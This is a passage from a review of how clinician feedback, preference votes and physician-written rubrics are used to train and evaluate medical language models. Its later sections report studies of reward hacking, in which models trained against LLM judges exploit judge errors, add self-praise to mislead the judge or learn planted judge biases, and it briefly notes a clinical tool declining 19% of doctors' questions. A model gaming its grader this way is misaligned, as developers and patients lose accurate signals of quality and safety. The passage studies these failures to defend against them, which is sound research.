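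The most important missing detail is the test design, because CHUV used the clinicians' work both to align the model and to assess it. If the same clinicians did both, an improvement would show that the model had learned their preferences, which doctors at another hospital might not share.

Carra gives five reasons for a hospital to have its own model: patient privacy, adaptation to the local context, control over the model throughout its life, integration with electronic health records, and independence from any one vendor. Mary-Anne Hartley, the head of LiGHT, argues similarly in IO+'s *EPFL launches the world's first fully open medical LLMs* that external companies' priorities may not match local needs. But a hospital could get most of these benefits by running any openly available model on its own computers. Only adaptation to the local context, such as local guidelines, clearly requires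 feedback from the hospital's clinicians, and the detailed results for that benefit are missing.

### Meditron-3 in intensive care

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical Large Language Models in Intensive Care Medicine* (Klug, Burger and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about Meditron-3 itself, apparently without the hospital's extra training. Eight specialists at a Swiss university hospital wrote 200 questions, and Meditron-3 answered each one twice. The specialists chose the better answer and then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on ten dimensions.

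The model scored highest on communication and clarity (4.10) and on fairness (4.07). It scored lowest on relevance and completeness (3.06) and also had a modest score for following guidelines (3.33). The specialists rated no other model, so these scores can't show whether a different one would have done better.

The specialists often disagreed about which answer was better. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.30. If raters choose each of two options half the time, this means that two raters agree about 65% of the time. The disagreement may be partly because both answers came from the same model and were often similar in quality.

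This level of disagreement would add a lot of noise to training. Suppose clinicians vote independently and each has the same chance of picking the answer that most colleagues would pick. Agreement on 65% of pairs then implies that this chance is about 77%, so nearly a quarter of single votes would go against the majority view. Taking the majority of three votes would raise the chance to about 87%, but would take three times as much of the specialists' time.

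The noise also varied between questions. Answers scored higher on every dimension when the specialists agreed, and disagreement was greater where answers followed guidelines less closely (a correlation of −0.43). Hard questions may explain both patterns, since the model answers them badly and experts disagree about what a good answer is. If so, preference data would be least reliable on the questions where the model most needs correcting.

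### Clinicians check the instructions for synthetic data

LiGHT's next family of models relied on clinicians at an earlier stage. In *Fully Open Meditron* (Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues, 2026), four physicians corrected the prompts that another model used to write training examples. The developers call the project fully open because they published the medical training data, code and weights, and applied their method to base models whose makers had done the same. Developers of most "open" medical models publish the weights but not the full data and methods.

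The team combined eight public sets of medical questions with examples written by GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Some of the new examples were exam questions, some drew on 46,469 clinical guidelines, and others were vignettes modelled on those clinicians had written for MOOVE. The synthetic vignettes filled gaps in the source data. Emergency care made up 38.7% of the vignettes, compared with 15.0% of the source data, and life-threatening cases made up 31.8%, compared with 8.6%.

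Before generating examples in bulk, the physicians reviewed the prompts and three sample question-and-answer pairs for each prompt. They found that the rules against "controversial" and "outdated" content needed refining to preserve treatments that are standard in poorer settings. They also added instructions to include a location and a realistic course of disease, and to exclude weak sources and phrasing that assumed an American hospital. A case description could include misleading details, as real cases do, but the answer had to follow the evidence.

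The San Francisco hospital teams also had experts correct prompts, but those corrections did not change the model's weights. Here, one correction could affect thousands of training examples and, through them, the weights. Mistakes could spread the same way. About 64% of the training material was synthetic. Reviewing three pairs per prompt can catch a flaw that appears in most examples but will usually miss a rare one. For questions with a known answer, the team used rejection sampling, generating up to eight answers until one matched the known answer. This check doesn't work for open-ended cases.

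Training used conventional fine-tuning, with no preference training. Every tuned model had a higher average score across five medical benchmarks than its base model. The largest, Apertus-70B, improved from 47.2% to 53.8%. When an LLM judge compared answers to 12,602 MOOVE prompts, the tuned models had win rates of 67.2% to 92% against their base models.

The researchers removed one part of the training data at a time to see what it contributed.

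| Training data for Apertus-70B | Average benchmark score | Win rate against the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 53.8% | 79.6% |
| Without the public question sets | 49.7% | 73.4% |
| Without synthetic exam questions | 52.7% | 78.7% |
| Without guideline questions | 54.3% | 78.7% |
| Without synthetic MOOVE vignettes | 53.7% | 75.5% |

The public question sets, which needed no new work from clinicians, helped most. The vignettes modelled on clinicians' cases added about four points to the win rate, but the test prompts also came from MOOVE and so resembled them. The guideline questions made little difference. No run used the uncorrected prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how much the physicians' corrections helped.

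One of the tuned models started from Gemma 3 27B, the same base as Google's MedGemma. The judge preferred the LiGHT version to MedGemma in 58.6% of comparisons. But MedGemma scored higher on the benchmark average (60.7% against 58.6%) and on the MedQA exam questions (86.1% against 77.6%).

The judge is a weak guide to safety. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compared it with 204 human raters, and it agreed with them less than the median rater did. It was also worse than clinicians at distinguishing answers by harmlessness and fairness, and the researchers consider it unsuitable for deciding whether a model is harmless and fair enough to use.

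### Is a specialised medical model worth having?

In June 2026, researchers from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin published a study in *Nature Medicine* that challenged the value of specialising AI tools for medicine. They compared three general models with two commercial tools for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. According to Dennstädt in *Medicine*, the systems answered 500 MedQA questions, 500 tasks from HealthBench (a benchmark with scoring criteria written by physicians), and 100 questions that doctors at NYU Langone had put to the hospital's own GPT system. Twelve physicians rated the answers to the NYU Langone questions from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them.

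| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Doctors' own questions (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google Search AI Overview | Not tested | Not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models did best on all three tests, and the specialised tools did no better on doctors' own questions than the AI summary at the top of a Google search. Dennstädt reports that the physicians' safety ratings did not differ significantly between systems. UpToDate Expert AI, one of the specialised tools, declined to answer 19% of the doctors' questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models.

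Within weeks, a second study reached the opposite conclusion. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 US physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 questions in their own specialties. The answers came from OpenEvidence, Gemini 3.1 Pro and newer versions of the GPT and Claude models. The main measure was the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, sources, completeness and ease of checking.

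Each study took its real questions from users of one of the competing products, a GPT system in the NYU study and OpenEvidence in Feng's, and doctors may well ask the two products different questions. OpenEvidence also helped plan the data collection for Feng's study, ran the survey and paid the physicians, although none of the researchers worked for the company and the statistician did not know which system was which. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account still preferred its answers on accuracy, by 22.6 points compared with 33.8 among account holders.

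The source of the questions can't fully explain why the two studies disagree, because both also used HealthBench. When the NYU team scored answers against the benchmark's criteria, OpenEvidence scored 25 points below GPT-5.2. When physicians in the second study compared answers to HealthBench questions directly, OpenEvidence beat the general models on accuracy by 14.1 points. The studies used different versions of GPT and Claude and different samples of questions, but a reversal this large still suggests that written criteria and physicians' choices favor different qualities.

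Neither study tested Meditron or any other hospital's model. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that the NYU researchers themselves suggest hospitals develop models on their own data and use general models for less sensitive tasks. The conflicting results weaken one argument for a model like Lausanne's, that medical specialisation by itself makes answers better, but they don't affect the arguments from privacy and control.

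### Popular models and harmful answers

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, a study from the LiGHT laboratory, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 MOOVE votes by at least 736 clinicians on answers from 13 models and concluded that clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to safety. They counted an answer as failing a criterion if a clinician rated it −1, meaning it could mislead or leave out something important, or −2, meaning it was dangerous or seriously misleading.

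The first column of figures below gives each model's Bradley-Terry score, which summarises its wins and losses. The table covers eight of the models.

| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% |
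| Llama 3.3 70B, Meditron version | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

The two most popular models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are 0.09 apart in popularity score, so GPT-OSS-120B should win 1 / (1 + e^(−0.09)), or about 52%, of votes between them. But clinicians rated its answers as harmlessness failures two and a half times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Across the 12 models with published figures, popularity and harmlessness failures are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about −0.06 calculated from those figures.

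The scores imply that clinicians would choose LiGHT's Meditron version of Llama 3.3 over the original about 57% of the time, but it failed on harmlessness more than twice as often. GPT-OSS-120B, which had the highest failure rate of all 12 models, generated the synthetic training data for LiGHT's Fully Open Meditron. The team had chosen it for its performance on medical training questions.

The models answered different cases, which is a serious weakness in these comparisons, as Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge. Specialties chose which models to test, and some cases were far harder than others. Clinicians rated 31.2% of answers in pathology as harmlessness failures, but only 1.4% in reproductive health. Suppose two equally safe models both had these failure rates. If pathology made up 20% of the first model's cases and 56% of the second's, with reproductive health making up the rest, their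 overall failure rates would be 7.4% and 18.1%. That difference is about the same as the gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B.

Case mix distorts preference scores less than failure rates, because both models in a pair answer the same case. A popular model may therefore have a high failure rate because clinicians gave it difficult cases. Images explain some of the differences in the table. Clinicians rated 86.9% of answers about electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) as inaccurate, and GPT-4o was among the models given these tracings. Neither of the two most popular models was given image cases, so their gap must come from something else, possibly the mix of specialties.

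### Do clinicians vote for unsafe answers?

Comparing a clinician's vote with the same clinician's ratings of the same pair of answers avoids the problem of case mix. Elhassan and colleagues had complete data for 5,168 pairs, about a fifth of the total. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| Criterion | Chosen answer rated worse | No better | Tied | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
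| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 46.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 39.0% | 36.9% | 61.0% |

When their ratings of two answers differed, clinicians chose the more harmless answer 93% of the time and the more accurate one 97% of the time. The researchers stress that 46.0% of votes went to an answer no safer than the other, but in nearly all of these cases the clinician had rated both answers equally harmless, so the vote had to reflect something else.

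Those figures may make the votes look better than they are. In the intensive care study, the specialists voted first and rated afterwards. If the MOOVE clinicians did the same, some may have rated their chosen answer higher on every criterion because they had just chosen it. Ratings by a second clinician who had not seen the vote would be a stricter test. Still, the evidence gives little support to the idea that doctors knowingly choose a more polished answer over a safer one.

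A model can nonetheless win more votes than a safer one even if clinicians never vote for a harmful answer. Suppose two models answer the same 100 cases. Model A gives a harmful answer in 18 cases and Model B in seven, never in the same case, and clinicians always vote for the safe answer. Model B wins 18 votes from these cases and Model A wins seven. Both answers are safe in the other 75 cases, so clinicians choose on other grounds. If Model A wins 45 of those because it tends to be more thorough, it gets 52 of the 100 votes.

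A vote against a dangerous answer counts as much as a vote for a slightly fuller one, and safe pairs are usually more common. Adding voters would make the 52% more precise, but it would not show that Model A is more dangerous.

Elhassan and colleagues propose reversing a clinician's vote when the clinician prefers one answer but rates the other as more harmless or more accurate, then recalculating the scores. They report that this changed the order of the models, moving several more cautious ones up. But it can reverse the votes on at most about 6% of the pairs with complete data. In the example above it would reverse none, and Model A would stay ahead. They also recommend publishing failure rates beside preference scores, which would show the difference, provided the models had answered the same cases.

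### What sways a vote

To see what clinicians respond to, Elhassan and colleagues tried to predict each vote from differences between the two answers. They measured success with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 if the differences don't help and 1 if they predict every vote with certainty. To make this easier to interpret, the last column converts it to the probability that the statistical model typically gave to the clinician's actual choice, using the geometric mean.

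| Information used | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% |
| Whether the answer refused or urged further care | 0.0002 | 50% |
| Ratings for accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, and ratings for clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| All of these | 0.731 | 83% |

The researchers conclude that "surface" features explain slightly more of the vote than safety does, but the difference is very small (75% versus 73%). The label "surface" is also questionable, because clarity and completeness were clinicians' own ratings, not counts of headings or bullet points. An answer that leaves out a warning sign is incomplete and may also be dangerous, which is why the Med-PaLM raters counted missing information as a fault.

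The two kinds of information also overlap heavily. If they were independent, their pseudo-R² values should add up to roughly the full model's 0.731, but they total 1.139. Clinicians who found an answer safer generally also found it clearer and more complete. The analysis can't show which of these judgements led to the vote, or whether a general liking for the answer led to all of them.

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes another project, a website where clinicians enter their own questions, see answers from two unnamed models, and choose one. The project also asked clinicians for their reasons. By November 2025 the site had collected 1,571 preferences, 153 of them with a written reason. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, about a fifth concerned accuracy, and about a tenth concerned the use of references.

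These proportions don't show that clinicians value detail above accuracy, because nobody will cite accuracy as the reason for choosing between two correct answers. The reasons also varied with the task. Detail accounted for 75% of the reasons given for documentation, while presentation and clarity made up 60% for messages and explanations for patients. Wu and colleagues point out that a persuasive wrong answer could still win, because no one checks the votes against the facts.

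Studies disagree about how much length matters by itself. The answers that MedArena's clinicians preferred had a median of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for those they rejected. Once the researchers accounted for the models' overall quality and for formatting, length no longer predicted the choice, but bold text did. Lists counted slightly against an answer. Adjusting for style barely changed the ranking of the models, although the top model fell to third.

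Feng and colleagues found a stronger link between length and score. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy score was +6.1 points when its answer was the longer of the two and −25.5 when it was the shorter. Claude Opus 4.8 showed a similar swing. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, which may help explain why it came last. Longer answers could be more accurate, for example because they include necessary qualifications, but physicians may also take detail as a sign of knowledge. OpenEvidence had a positive score whether its answer was longer or shorter, so length can't explain its lead.

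A model's rank also depends on which models it is compared with and which cases it is given. GPT-4o was among the three most popular models on MedArena but came last on MOOVE. It was mostly compared with models of its own generation or older on MedArena, and with newer ones such as GPT-5 on MOOVE, where many of its cases also included images. A hospital that picked a model from either leaderboard would be relying on a ranking based on a different mix of questions from its own and a different set of models from the one it was choosing among.

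### Training on the votes

The same problem affects training. DPO, like a leaderboard, gives no extra weight to pairs in which one answer is dangerous. If most pairs contain two safe answers, most of the training will teach the model to be fuller or clearer. That could help a model like Meditron-3, which intensive care specialists marked down for completeness, but it leaves fewer examples that teach the model about harm. DPO also tends to produce long answers, and any preference for length among the clinicians could make them longer still.

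Developers could use MOOVE's ratings to correct this, either by giving more weight to pairs in which one answer received a negative rating for harmlessness or by collecting extra votes on those pairs to reduce noise. The published studies test neither approach, and CHUV has not said how it used the ratings to train its model.

A hospital could check the result by having about 150 answers from each model rated, which would give it an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harmlessness failure rates of 18% and 7%. Detecting a difference of one or two percentage points would take thousands of ratings. Both models should answer the same cases, which should include enough emergencies and other high-risk situations for harmful answers to appear.

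## Physician-written scoring criteria as a training signal

A rubric makes explicit why a clinician prefers one answer to another, which a vote doesn't record. Developers can use an answer's score on the rubric as the reward in reinforcement learning.

### How a rubric becomes a score

Each criterion carries points, which are negative for harmful content. An LLM judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points. A common formula is

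score = (points for all criteria met, including negative ones) / (highest possible total)

with anything below zero counted as zero.

Suppose a user writes that half an hour ago her father's face drooped on one side and his speech became slurred, and asks whether he should take an aspirin and lie down. These are signs of a stroke. Aspirin could be dangerous because some strokes are bleeds, which only a scan can rule out. An invented rubric might look like this:

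| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | +10 | Met | Met |
| Tells the user to note when the symptoms began | +5 | Met | Not met |
| Says the father should not eat or drink | +3 | Met | Not met |
| Uses plain language | +2 | Met | Met |
| Recommends aspirin | −8 | Met | Not met |
| Total, out of a possible 20 | | 12 | 12 |

Both answers score 0.60, so training on this rubric would not favour either, although only Answer A contains dangerous advice. With a penalty of 12 points, Answer A would score 0.40 and training would favour Answer B. Choosing the size of the penalty is a clinical judgement about how much useful content could make up for dangerous advice.

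*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) uses a slightly different formula that gives points for avoiding a fault. Both answers would then score 20/28, or 0.71, and a useless reply that never mentioned aspirin would score 0.29 instead of zero. Apart from the cut-off at zero, the two formulas always rank answers to the same question in the same order. GRPO compares only answers to the same question, so the choice of points matters much more than the choice of formula.

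### HealthBench

The best-known public collection of physician-written criteria is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a user's message for the model to answer. According to TechRound, 262 doctors from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. A response that meets a criterion either earns up to 10 points or incurs a penalty. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 1,000 of the conversations form a "Hard" subset, and that models' worst-case scores were about a third lower than their averages.

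GPT-4.1 marks the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI found that GPT-4.1's marks agreed with doctors' marks about as well as doctors agreed with each other. That is a reasonable standard for an automatic judge, but it would be easy to meet if the doctors often disagreed.

In April 2026 OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' own use of chatbots for consultations, documentation and research. About a third of its examples come from doctors trying to expose weaknesses in the models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians, while doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7.

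OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives more recent scores. OpenAI now adjusts them for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria. On HealthBench Hard, for example, an answer loses 3.92 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and gains at the same rate below that length. The table shows adjusted scores, with unadjusted scores in brackets.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
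|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 (58.4) | 57.0 (55.6) | 58.3 (56.9) |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 (33.8) | 33.1 (31.1) | 36.6 (34.2) |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 (57.2) | 60.5 (64.1) | 64.7 (68.2) |

GPT-6 Astra's unadjusted score on the original benchmark is lower than GPT-5.5's, so the improvement in its adjusted score comes entirely from shorter answers. Shorter answers also account for most of the gain on the Hard subset. OpenAI believes the original benchmark is approaching a "noise ceiling", where differences between the best models are hard to distinguish from random variation in scoring, and recommends the Professional version instead.

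### Clinicians correct 7,034 rubrics

HealthBench was designed for testing, but *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project by Ant Group and two Chinese universities, used clinicians' criteria for training. The researchers first tried conventional fine-tuning. They gave GPT-5.1 the rubric for each of 3,000 HealthBench questions and had it write three answers per question, then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate those answers. Qwen3-4B's score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on 2,000 other HealthBench questions showed no lasting improvement.

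For the main project, the team took 103,575 prompts with pairs of answers from public preference datasets, mainly Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between unnamed models. GPT-5.1 picked out the 7,034 medical ones. Because the original votes came from ordinary users, three physicians voted again on each pair, and the majority decided which answer was better. They were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs, so any two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. Physicians agreed with the original users only 60% to 64% of the time.

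GPT-5.1 then received the question, both answers and the physicians' choice, and drafted 7 to 20 criteria. One physician reviewed each draft, marking incorrect items, clarifying ambiguous ones and adding clinically important checks that were missing. A second physician audited the changes, and the rubric went back for another round if the two disagreed. They settled 75.3% of rubrics in one round, 15.4% in two and the rest in three. Many edits concerned what mattered in a particular situation, how much weight to give safety, and how to talk to the patient, rather than factual errors.

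The work took 111 physicians a total of 632 hours and cost $15,173, or only about $2.16 per rubric. Each rubric took 5.4 minutes of physician time, covering at least one review and one audit, and possibly the three votes as well. A physician therefore spent only one or two minutes on each task, which is enough to spot an obvious omission but not to check a dose or look up a guideline.

### From rubrics to principles

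Physicians can't review a rubric for every question a model might see in training, so Lyu and colleagues looked for patterns that recurred across the corrected rubrics. With physicians' help, they classified questions by urgency, kind of uncertainty, whether the user was a health professional, and which of 21 types of task the question involved. They grouped similar criteria within each category, summarised each group as a principle, and revised the principles with physicians to produce a final list of 119.

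One principle is that when a question can't be settled without an examination or a test, the answer should state that limit, avoid a definite diagnosis or dose, and suggest a low-risk way to find out more. Another is that when a problem might be urgent, the answer should explain this calmly and list the next steps in order, including when and where to seek care.

To write a rubric for a new question, GPT-5.1 classifies the question, retrieves the matching principles (about 23 on average) and turns them into 7 to 20 specific criteria. The stroke question above would be classified as an emergency question from a layperson, so its rubric should require the answer to tell the user to get urgent help. The team produced rubrics for another 16,872 questions this way. Physicians did not have to write these rubrics, so a wrong classification could produce an unsuitable one without anyone noticing.

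The researchers trained two Qwen models with GRPO, sampling eight answers per question. Qwen3-32B judged the answers. In a test on HealthBench questions, it gave the same verdict as GPT-4.1 on 87.6% of criteria.

The principles can also improve answers without training. A model drafts an answer, receives criteria written for that question, and revises the draft. This raised HealthBench-Hard scores for several models, but the gains levelled off after a few revisions.

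### What the clinicians' corrections added

The table shows the results in per cent. LLMEval-Med is a separate medical benchmark that combines expert checklists with an LLM judge.

| Model and training rubrics | HealthBench-Hard | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med, reasoning | LLMEval-Med, safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no further training | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
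| Drafts corrected by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Rubrics from principles, same questions | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| Rubrics from principles, 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, no further training | 15.0 | 46.8 | 54.9 | 67.0 |
| Rubrics from principles, all questions | 33.4 | 59.5 | 59.8 | 79.8 |

On HealthBench-Hard, the small model gained 16.0 points when trained with the uncorrected draft rubrics and 17.7 points with the rubrics physicians had corrected. The 1.7-point difference could be chance on 1,000 questions. On the full benchmark, the corrections added a more convincing 4.1 points. But the safety score was 3.6 points lower with the corrected rubrics than with the drafts, which does not fit well with the researchers' view that physicians' edits made safety-critical behaviour more consistent.

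The drafts already reflected expert feedback, because GPT-5.1 was told which answer the physicians had preferred. An experiment with drafts based on the original users' votes instead would have shown how much the physicians' preferences helped.

Rubrics based on the principles did about as well as the ones physicians had corrected individually, so teams that can't afford 7,000 reviews could use the principles instead. Adding more questions then improved all four scores. In a separate test with a fixed computing budget, training once or twice on many questions worked better than training repeatedly on a few.

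Lyu and colleagues emphasise that the larger model, which scored 33.4% on HealthBench-Hard, outscored much bigger systems. They compared it with 2025 models: OpenAI's o3 (31.6%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (18.5%), GPT-4.1 (16.0%), DeepSeek-R1 (15.1%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (15.0%). Baichuan-M2, a medical model of similar size, scored higher (34.7%).

### Why use criteria instead of votes?

Criteria have two practical advantages over votes. People can inspect them, so two physicians who disagree about a rubric can argue over a single line. They can also be reused, whereas a vote applies only to one pair of answers. ClinAlign is good evidence that reuse works, since principles drawn from 7,034 questions produced useful rubrics for thousands of others.

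Third, rubrics let developers give safety more weight. On MOOVE, a vote against a dangerous answer counted no more than a vote for a slightly more complete one, but a rubric can subtract any number of points for dangerous advice. ClinAlign made little use of this. Its drafting prompt specified criteria "in positive, additive form", and the output format had no field for points. A positive criterion can still require an answer to avoid something, but an answer might then lose no more for recommending aspirin to a stroke patient than for using a technical term.

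ClinAlign also doesn't show that training on criteria improves a model more than training on votes. The team had physicians' votes on all 7,034 pairs and could have used them for DPO, but did not include that comparison in its main experiments.

### When the judge is wrong

Rubric scores are as open to reward hacking as a reward model's scores. A model can raise its score by exploiting the judge's mistakes. If the judge missed the aspirin in Answer A, the score would rise from 0.60 to a perfect 1.00, and training would make such answers more common.

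Mahmoud and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which models added flattering evaluations of their own answers that could mislead the judge. In their own experiments at Scale AI, an AI data company, they measured how often training exploits a judge's errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with one of two judges. GPT-4o mini, the weaker judge, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 82.9% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1%.

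At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge newly accepted. With the weaker judge, all three panel models rejected 39% of these criteria at first and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%. The model's HealthBench score rose throughout training with the stronger judge, but with the weaker judge it peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

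The errors fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required warnings. In the second, it gave credit for something the answer only implied. In the third, it accepted a related but different point, or anything on the right topic. Both judges made these errors in nearly the same proportions, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. Criteria that each require one explicit statement should reduce the first kind.

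By this standard, ClinAlign's judge looks mediocre. Its 87.6% agreement falls between the two judges' rates, although it was measured against GPT-4.1 rather than the panel. ClinAlign's training usually stopped within 20 steps, when scores levelled off, which may have left little time for this kind of gaming to develop. But the projects used different training settings, so their step counts aren't directly comparable.

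Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied judges' biases by deliberately adding biases to the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench questions and added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. Training without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the self-praise bonus, the score fell below its starting point, to 36.1. With the bonus for particular words, it rose by only 1.6 points.

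The model began exploiting some biases before step 100 and another only at step 460. It tended to find a bias sooner when the favoured feature appeared more often in good answers. This is worrying for medicine because disclaimers, lists of warning signs and similar features often accompany good advice, so a model could easily discover a judge's bias toward them. On the HealthBench questions, the model never learned to exploit one planted bias, a preference for a particular format.

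### What the rubric leaves out

A perfect judge would not solve the problem, because training does not reward qualities that the rubric omits. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare a model's answers from before and after it was trained with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when not given it.

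When they judged without the rubric, the panel also rated five qualities from 1 to 7. Only completeness improved.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while under 9% rewarded it for being correct or avoiding a fault. During training, answers grew longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. It's easy to list the facts an answer should mention but almost impossible to list every way it could mislead. ConRub-Med found something similar when it removed the penalty for incorrect content.

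There are two reasons not to apply these figures directly to physicians' rubrics. First, a program generated the rubrics in this experiment, whereas about 22% of the weight in HealthBench's physician-written criteria concerns correctness or avoiding faults. Second, all the judges were language models, so the study doesn't establish that doctors would have preferred the original answers. Clinicians on MOOVE and MedArena often favoured fuller answers, and might have minded the extra length less than the models did.

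### Training and testing on similar criteria

A model trained on rubrics will probably do well on a test that uses rubrics, even if patients would notice little difference. GPT-5.1 wrote ClinAlign's criteria with instructions to focus on safety, accuracy, uncertainty, completeness and clarity. HealthBench's physicians wrote their criteria independently, but those criteria reward many of the same qualities. The training and test questions came from different sources, so the model could not simply have memorised the test. It could still have learned habits, some of them medically sound, that earn points on most rubrics, such as listing warning signs and saying when to see a doctor.

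More recent scores are also a reason for caution. The 30-billion-parameter ClinAlign model scored 33.4% on HealthBench-Hard, close to GPT-6 Astra's unadjusted 34.2%. Training on rubrics probably taught the model to do well on this kind of test, rather than to give medical advice almost as good as GPT-6 Astra's. The length of its answers may also explain part of its score. If they averaged 3,000 characters, for instance, OpenAI's length adjustment would reduce the score to about 25.6%.

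ClinAlign's other results are mixed. The larger model's score on Arena-Hard, a test of general requests, rose from 33.9% to 74.6%, so the training helped beyond medicine, or at least produced responses that another automatic judge scored higher. Medical reasoning improved by only 4.9 points. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their method mostly improves the quality of responses and does little for multi-step reasoning.

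Blind comparisons by physicians who have not seen the rubrics would be a better test. OpenAI has run a similar comparison. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses and that the company turns their feedback into rubrics. A separate panel of physicians then compared answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, older models and other physicians, and rated the new model highest on accuracy, completeness and communication. The use of human judges is a strength, although OpenAI was testing its own product.

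### Ways to make gaming harder

The simplest remedy is a better judge, but it costs more. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They used a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only for a check every 20 steps because it cost at least 20 times as much per token. The score from the stronger judge on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from the training judge kept rising, to 72%.

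Their remedy is to ignore a random selection of criteria at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing on the steps where that criterion is ignored, while a generally better answer still scores well. All the answers to a question must be scored on the same criteria, or their scores would not be comparable. The table shows the average HealthBench-Hard score given by the stronger judge late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

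| Model size | Peak, all criteria | Late, all criteria | Late, about 30% ignored | Late, about 50% ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 31.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 4 billion weights | 27.9% | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 19.8% | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |

The method slowed the decline without raising the peak much. For all three model sizes, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a better model than continuing with some criteria ignored. A developer who can occasionally check the model with a stronger judge could stop training before the decline.

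Random selection works less well when several criteria are nearly the same. If three criteria all reward a clear layout and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together on only 12.5% of steps. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and keeping or dropping each group as a whole, which improved the results further.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to decide, without a stronger judge, when to stop training. They let the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable the same answers become when they remove the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. In their experiments, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

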